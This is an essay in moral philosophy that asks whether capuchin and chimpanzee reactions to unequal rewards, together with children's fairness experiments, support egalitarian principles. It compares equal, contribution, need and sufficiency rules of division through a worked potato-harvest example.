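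Singer thinks natural selection did little to favor equal concern for strangers. If he is right, a belief in treating strangers equally is harder to dismiss as an evolved reaction, but for the same reason, evidence of fairness in monkeys does little to support it.

Singer also needs some intuitions. He thinks that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which most people accept without proof. Someone who distrusted every intuition would have no basis for preferring Singer's conclusion to any other. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites James Woodward and John Allman, who view emotional intuitions more favourably, as harmless short-cuts. A quick reaction may be right, and on reflection a person can sometimes find a good reason for it that they had not noticed.

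### How realists reply

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) asks what follows if it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and what follows if it is false. If it is true, evolution led us in roughly the right direction by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain, even though it wasn't selecting for moral knowledge. If it is false, we are badly mistaken about value, and realists should admit it. Skarsaune argues that in either case Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about.

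We could defend equal treatment in the same way. If a society where people cooperate willingly is good, and a sense of fairness evolved because it helped people cooperate, then evolution pushed our judgements towards something good. The obvious objection is that this assumes a moral belief whose reliability is in question. Realists can reply that we can't check our eyesight without relying on some observation either. That seems a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but someone with quite different moral beliefs could use it to defend those beliefs too.

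In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the option that Street calls bad science. Artiga argues that the three main objections to it are flawed, and that a link between our moral attitudes and moral facts is less implausible than most philosophers assume. If Artiga is right, a moral belief's evolutionary history could count in its favour, but realists would still have to show that selection favoured accuracy about fairness in particular.

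Other realists point out that evolution also shaped how people reason about evidence. A handout for a philosophy course, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common response that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief. But it seems absurd that what the evidence supports should depend on our attitudes. This response is strongest against an argument that applies to every kind of judgment evolution shaped. Someone could still hold that mistakes about evidence usually hurt our ancestors more than mistakes about morality did.

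The fact that evolution caused a belief doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to give it up. A debunking argument also needs a principle about which causes make a belief untrustworthy. Joyce's pill makes one such principle plausible, but that principle applies only if we have no other grounds for the belief. People who have argued about equality, considered objections and changed their minds about particular cases may have other grounds.

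### Would the monkeys make any difference?

Of the four premises, "ought implies can" is true but gives no reason to prefer equal treatment over other ways of treating people. An intuition can count as evidence if it survives reflection, and the functional premise can support equal treatment when combined with a commitment to everyone's interests. But the most important evidence for both comes from people, since we have to reason with them to learn which intuitions survive reflection and study workplaces to learn whether unequal pay damages cooperation there.

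Suppose the 2003 experiment had failed, and all five capuchins had contentedly eaten their cucumber while their neighbours ate grapes. A woman whose employer paid her less than a man for the same job would still have the same complaint. If the monkeys' contentment wouldn't weaken her claim, it is hard to see how their refusals could strengthen it.

Primate evidence can still help explain why people have the intuitions they do. It could show, for example, that resentment at getting less appears without human language or culture, which studies of adult humans can't easily establish. That might matter to someone deciding how far to trust the intuition, but they would first need to decide whether natural selection makes such intuitions reliable, because the same finding would give Artiga more confidence in the intuition and Joyce less.

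The experiments bear more directly on how people should treat the animals themselves. Christen and Glock don't think that primates have a true sense of justice, but they argue that we shouldn't treat individual animals unequally without good reason if this causes frustration, envy or resentment. They reject the view, held by some philosophers, that we owe justice only to those who can make agreements with us, which would exclude monkeys. Their conclusion also needs the moral premise that it is wrong to upset an animal for no good reason, but few people would dispute that. This argument depends on the primate studies, because we can't learn what upsets a capuchin from what we know about humans.

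## Which rule of fair division would the evidence support?

Even if a sound moral premise linked the behaviour of monkeys to what people owe one another, we would still need to know which rule people should follow, because "equal treatment" can mean several things. Two people who earned something together could split it equally, divide it according to the work each did, give more to whoever needs more, or make sure that both have enough. The capuchins' refusals fit more than one of these rules.

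### Four ways to divide a harvest

Two neighbours, Nora and Tom, grow potatoes in a shared field and harvest 100 sacks. Nora worked 60 hours and Tom worked 40. Nora's household needs 30 sacks to get through the winter, and Tom's larger household needs 45.

If Nora and Tom divide the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks. If they divide it by contribution, each hour of work earns one sack, so Nora gets 60 and Tom gets 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces the idea behind this second rule to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, which allows different treatment for people who differ in a relevant way. Dividing by hours is also a form of equal treatment, because an hour of Nora's work counts the same as an hour of Tom's.

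In Karl Marx's ideal communist society, people would contribute according to their ability and receive according to their need. Tom's household needs one and a half times as much as Nora's, so dividing the sacks in proportion to need gives him 60 and her 40.

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not how much they have compared with others. "Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?" (2016) explains "enough" as what makes a person reasonably content, which may be more for one person than for another. If we take each household's winter needs as the standard of "enough", any division that gives Nora at least 30 sacks and Tom at least 45 is acceptable.

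| Rule | Nora (60 hours, needs 30) | Tom (40 hours, needs 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Contribution | 60 | 40 |
| Need | 40 | 60 |
| Enough for both | 30 to 55 | 45 to 70 |

Only the division by contribution leaves Tom's household short. Frankfurt's rule leaves 25 sacks over once both households have enough, and the neighbours need another rule to divide those. If they went by hours worked, Nora would end up with 45 sacks and Tom with 55. If the crop had produced only 60 sacks, the households could not both have enough, and the neighbours would again need another rule to decide who went short.

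It may also matter why Tom worked fewer hours. He may have preferred to go fishing, or he may have been nursing a sick child. Many philosophers who favour equality are luck egalitarians, who think it bad for one person to be worse off than another through no fault or choice of their own. They could accept a smaller share for Tom if he went fishing. The case is harder if he was nursing his child, because he chose that too. Temkin (2014) argues in *Illuminating Egalitarianism* that the real concern is unfairness between equally deserving people, and that luck and choice matter only as far as they affect it. Someone who is injured while saving a drowning child chose to help, but it may still be unfair that they end up worse off than others. The same reasoning would count against giving Tom a smaller share if he was nursing his child.

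### What the refusals fit

In the 2003 experiment, each capuchin handed over one stone for each piece of food, so the monkeys did the same work and only their rewards differed. A monkey that believed in equal shares or in reward by contribution would object to getting cucumber while a neighbour got a grape. A monkey that believed in division by need would also object if the two were about equally hungry. Only a monkey that believed in Frankfurt's rule would have no complaint, as long as cucumber was enough.

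The word "inequity" is ambiguous in the same way in research on people. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* describes inequity aversion in adults as a reaction to unequal divisions when need or effort is similar. In those cases the rules lead to the same division, so the reaction can't show which rule people are following.

The evidence fits the contribution rule less well, because neither capuchins nor chimpanzees have reliably objected when a neighbour did less work for the same food. Brosnan suggests that primates pay more attention to outcomes because they can see them, whereas judging a procedure may require knowing about motives and intentions. That explanation is plausible for motives but less so for work, because a monkey can see whether its neighbour handed over a stone.

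The evidence doesn't favour dividing by need or sufficiency either. If Schweinfurth and Call are right about feeding, well-fed capuchins object more than hungry ones, which may need the food too much to refuse it. The remaining explanations are a preference for equal shares regardless of work, or just a wish for the better food.

To separate the rules, an experimenter would have to vary work, need and reward independently. Suppose two capuchins pull in a tray holding ten pieces of food. One makes six of the ten pulls. The other makes four, but it has missed a meal and needs one and a half times as much food as the first. Either monkey can cancel both shares. If animals that followed a rule also objected when they themselves got less than their share under it, the objections under each rule would be as follows.

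| Harder worker's share / hungrier partner's share | Equal shares | Contribution | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | nobody | harder worker | hungrier partner |
| 6 / 4 | hungrier partner | nobody | hungrier partner |
| 4 / 6 | harder worker | harder worker | nobody |

Each rule allows exactly one of the three divisions. To test Frankfurt's rule as well, the experimenter would have to vary the total, so that sometimes neither monkey had enough.

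An animal that just hates having less than its partner would behave like one that believes in equal shares, so the experimenter would also have to check whether the monkey with six pieces ever cancelled the division. The hungrier monkey might accept any offer, so the well-fed monkey's choices would be more informative. If the well-fed monkey accepted four pieces beside a hungry partner but refused them beside a well-fed one that had done the same work, this would be good evidence that it took need into account.

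### Levelling down

Suppose Nora gets 60 sacks of the harvest and Tom gets 40, and a fire then destroys 20 of Nora's sacks. They now have equal shares, but Nora is worse off and Tom is no better off. According to the levelling-down objection, equality that comes about only by making someone worse off benefits nobody, so equality is not good in itself.

Temkin accepts that the fire makes things better in one respect. He also says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. But he doesn't conclude that we should blind the rest: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." The philosopher Hausman (2014) likewise points out that under a principle of equality, we can count levelling down as good in one respect without ever recommending it overall.

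Temkin thinks the objection assumes that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He replies with a case in which vicious sinners live better lives than benign saints. Most people think this is worse in one respect than a world where both get what they deserve, even if the saints are no better off there. The example shows that many people value something besides welfare, but critics could accept that desert matters in this way and still deny that equality does.

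Some philosophers avoid the objection by giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, however much anyone else has. On this view, called prioritarianism, the fire does no good. Temkin thinks prioritarianism leaves something out. He imagines a spaceship crew that can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet below. In one version, good luck has made the planet's people much better off than everyone else in the universe. In the other, they are just as well off as in the first, but bad luck has left them worse off than everyone else. A prioritarian has equally strong reasons to help in both cases, whereas Temkin thinks the crew should be willing to sacrifice more in the second.

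Rawls tried to avoid levelling down by allowing inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Suppose Nora would work only 40 hours if she had to share equally. The neighbours would then harvest 80 sacks and get 40 each. If she works 60 hours for 55 of the 100 sacks, Tom gets 45, so the unequal division is better for him too. Rawls meant this principle for the institutions of a whole society, but the same reasoning applies to the two neighbours. Critics such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen worry that talented people could use the principle to demand too much, since Nora might have been willing to work 60 hours for 50 sacks.

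The capuchin's refusal is worse than levelling down because, as Henrich pointed out, it widens the gap between the two monkeys. So valuing equality for its own sake gives someone no extra reason to approve of the outcome.

### What children reject

Children will level down when they can. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) used a game in which two children face each other across a device with a tray of sweets for each. One child chooses between a green handle, which gives each child the sweets on their own tray, and a red handle, which drops all the sweets into a middle bowl that neither can reach. A child who rejects one sweet when the other would get four reduces the gap from three to zero but wastes five sweets.

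The researchers recruited children aged four to nine in Boston parks. In the first experiment, with 124 pairs, the experimenter chose some of the divisions and drew cards to decide the others. Children rejected unequal divisions as often when the cards decided as when the experimenter chose, so they were probably not trying to get a better offer from the experimenter. Chimpanzees at Leipzig, by contrast, refused far more often when a person handed out the food than when a machine did.

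In the second experiment, some children played without a partner. They still often rejected one sweet when four lay on the other tray, which suggests disappointment at missing out. But children rejected the one sweet more often when another child would get the four. They rejected the larger amount almost only when another child was there. Unlike the pooled animal data, these results show an effect of social comparison beyond disappointment.

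Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, ran the game with 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children making the decisions were aged four to 15. In all seven societies, children came to reject getting one treat when the other child would get four. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, and Mexican children by ten. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject getting four when the other child would get one. They did so several years later, at about nine or ten according to Boston College.

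A child who believed in equal shares would reject both the smaller and the larger share, so the universal finding, that children reject the smaller one, doesn't show a belief in equality. Blake and colleagues suggest that this rejection may be an early sense of fairness that covers only unfairness to oneself, or a way to avoid falling behind competitors. They note that the Mexican children came from a small Maya community and mostly knew their partners, so the children may have felt less competitive or envious.

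Other evidence supports the second explanation, at least for younger children. In an experiment by Mark Sheskin and colleagues, described in Nautilus, five- and six-year-olds could choose two prize tokens each for themselves and another child, or one for themselves and none for the other. They preferred the second option, which left both children with fewer tokens but put the child choosing ahead.

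Rejecting the larger share is better evidence of a belief in equal shares. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found that children in Finland as young as five would also rather throw something away than keep more than another child. But Blake and colleagues think culture influences this behaviour more than it influences rejecting the smaller share. Children may learn it from adults who trade a lot with strangers and expect equal division, or adopt it to win a good reputation. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own norms.

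Reputation does seem to matter. Nautilus also describes a study by Alex Shaw and colleagues in which children had to divide a good prize and a worse one between themselves and another child. Those aged nine to 11 chose to flip a coin 53% of the time, compared with 37% of younger children. When they could flip it in private, they reported that it landed in their favour 62% of the time.

Blake and colleagues did not test children in foraging or herding societies, and they note that children who accept the larger share may stop doing so as adults. Like the token exchange task, the game cannot distinguish equal division from division by contribution. Neither child works for the treats, so both rules give equal shares. McAuliffe told Boston College that the experiment was "a very nice, isolated case of distributive justice", and that the real world is much more complex. Culture seems to affect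 which rule children follow when the two conflict. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* (2022) reports that societies differ in how far merit or equality prevails as children grow up.

### Unfairness or inequality?

In 2017 the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people care about fairness, not equality. Bertram (2017) says in *The poverty of psychology* that the inequalities these psychologists found people willing to tolerate were differences in money and differences that result from choice.

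Surveys also suggest that few people want everyone to have the same amount of money. In-Mind's *Fair enough?* reports that Americans would ideally give the richest fifth of people about 32% of national wealth, more than three times the share they would give the poorest fifth. With complete equality, each fifth would have 20%. Americans would also like a chief executive to earn about seven times as much as a factory worker.

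These answers allow for a good deal of inequality, but not every kind. *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), a report from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, says that people judge an inequality partly by its causes, and disagree about what caused existing inequalities. Two people could therefore agree that hard work deserves more pay and still disagree about a rich man's fortune, because one thinks he earned it and the other thinks he was lucky.

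People also disagree about what fairness requires. *What Is Fair?* (2024) describes a large experiment in the United States on two principles, that people who perform equally well should get equal pay and that people who perform better should get more. The two often conflict. Suppose a manager has one bonus to give and three workers, two equally good and the third worse. If one of the better workers gets the bonus, equal performers get different pay, but if nobody gets it, better performance earns nothing extra. Americans differed widely over which principle mattered more, and many paid a substantial cost to follow the one they preferred. Republican supporters were more likely to favour higher pay for better performance.

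Bertram objects that the psychologists refuted a view of equality that political philosophers don't hold. Someone with an exhausting job may need more money than others to be equally well off, so equality can require unequal pay. Many egalitarians also think equality requires different outcomes for people who make different choices. Bertram calls the psychologists' idea of fairness "equality-with-its-brain-switched-on". He adds that inequality of money still matters a great deal, partly because it can leave poorer people vulnerable to domination.

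Temkin replies similarly that concern about equality is part of concern about fairness. A child who gets one sweet when another gets two will immediately complain that it's unfair. But egalitarians needn't object if a falling tree branch leaves a criminal who escaped capture worse off than a law-abiding citizen.

These replies answer the claim that people's tolerance of some inequalities refutes egalitarianism. But they make it harder to use the monkeys' behavior as evidence for egalitarianism. If inequality is bad only when it is unfair, an animal's objection to a smaller reward supports egalitarianism only if the animal would accept the same reward when there was a good reason for the difference. Researchers have little evidence that capuchins or chimpanzees make that distinction.

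### Neighbours and strangers

Suppose Tom were a stranger who had answered Nora's advertisement for a partner, instead of her neighbour. He still worked 40 hours and his household still needs 45 sacks. Each of the four rules would give him the same share as before, because none of them takes friendship into account.

Primates' reactions to unequal rewards seem to depend on who is involved, but not consistently. Dominant animals react more strongly in some studies but not in others. Chimpanzees and bonobos have sometimes been more tolerant beside familiar companions, but Brosnan notes that male marmosets, small South American monkeys, reacted more when paired with their mate than with a stranger. In one study, more sociable chimpanzees reacted more strongly.

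The effect of friendship on the reaction is hard to test because animals usually choose whether to take part. Brosnan describes an attempt in which chimpanzees that got on well were more likely to pair up, so the researchers could not compare good relationships with bad ones. Most experiments also pair animals from the same social group, so they provide little evidence of how animals would treat strangers.

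Even if the pattern were clear, it would be a poor guide to who has a claim. If stronger reactions meant stronger claims, high-ranking and irritable people would be entitled to more than modest or patient ones. And if familiarity makes animals more tolerant, old neighbours would have weaker claims on each other than recent acquaintances. Someone who wanted to limit the claim to neighbours would need the opposite result. Brosnan notes that people are also more willing to accept unequal treatment from those close to them. They may expect things to even out over time, in which case their patience doesn't mean they have no claim.

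A person can also have a claim without reacting. Temkin imagines both his daughters have excellent lives, but one is luckier in everything and finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk. Her sister never finds one, doesn't know about the money, and wouldn't be envious if she did. If Temkin saw another bill floating towards the lucky daughter, he would hope the wind would blow it to her sister. He uses the story against Frankfurt, since both daughters have more than enough, but it also counts against tying claims to resentment.

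Studies of children suggest that people are not equally generous to everyone. According to Nautilus, the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave children chances to deprive another child of something, and told them whether that child went to their own school. Children aged eight and nine were spiteful towards schoolmates 41% of the time and towards others 44% of the time. At 12 and 13, the figures were 17% and 33%. The older children were less spiteful to both groups, but the gap was 16 percentage points, compared with three among the younger children.

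Antfolk and colleagues also asked Finnish children to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger. The children could give everyone the same number only by throwing one away. The researchers found no sign, however, that children's aversion to getting more than others came from favouring relatives or expecting something in return.

The primate evidence could support a limited claim. If fair division matters because it keeps partners working together, it matters among people who cooperate. This reason applies to Nora and Tom, whether they are old friends or have just met, but not to a distant village whose harvest has failed. Under a rule that divides by need, or one that ensures everyone has enough, that village might have a stronger claim to Nora's spare potatoes than Tom does.

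To extend the claim to everyone, egalitarians usually start from the idea that all people have equal moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this idea didn't exist for much of history, and that its defenders had to argue against people who believed nature had made some groups inferior. Jean-Jacques Rousseau blamed social institutions for most inequality among men, but thought the inequality between men and women was natural. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft replied that women's upbringing had made them seem inferior, much as Rousseau had said of other inequalities. Ottobah Cugoano, whom slavers had kidnapped as a child in 1770, argued in 1787 that nobody is a slave by nature. Defenders of American slavery later claimed that nature supported it, because the strong rule the weak in every species.
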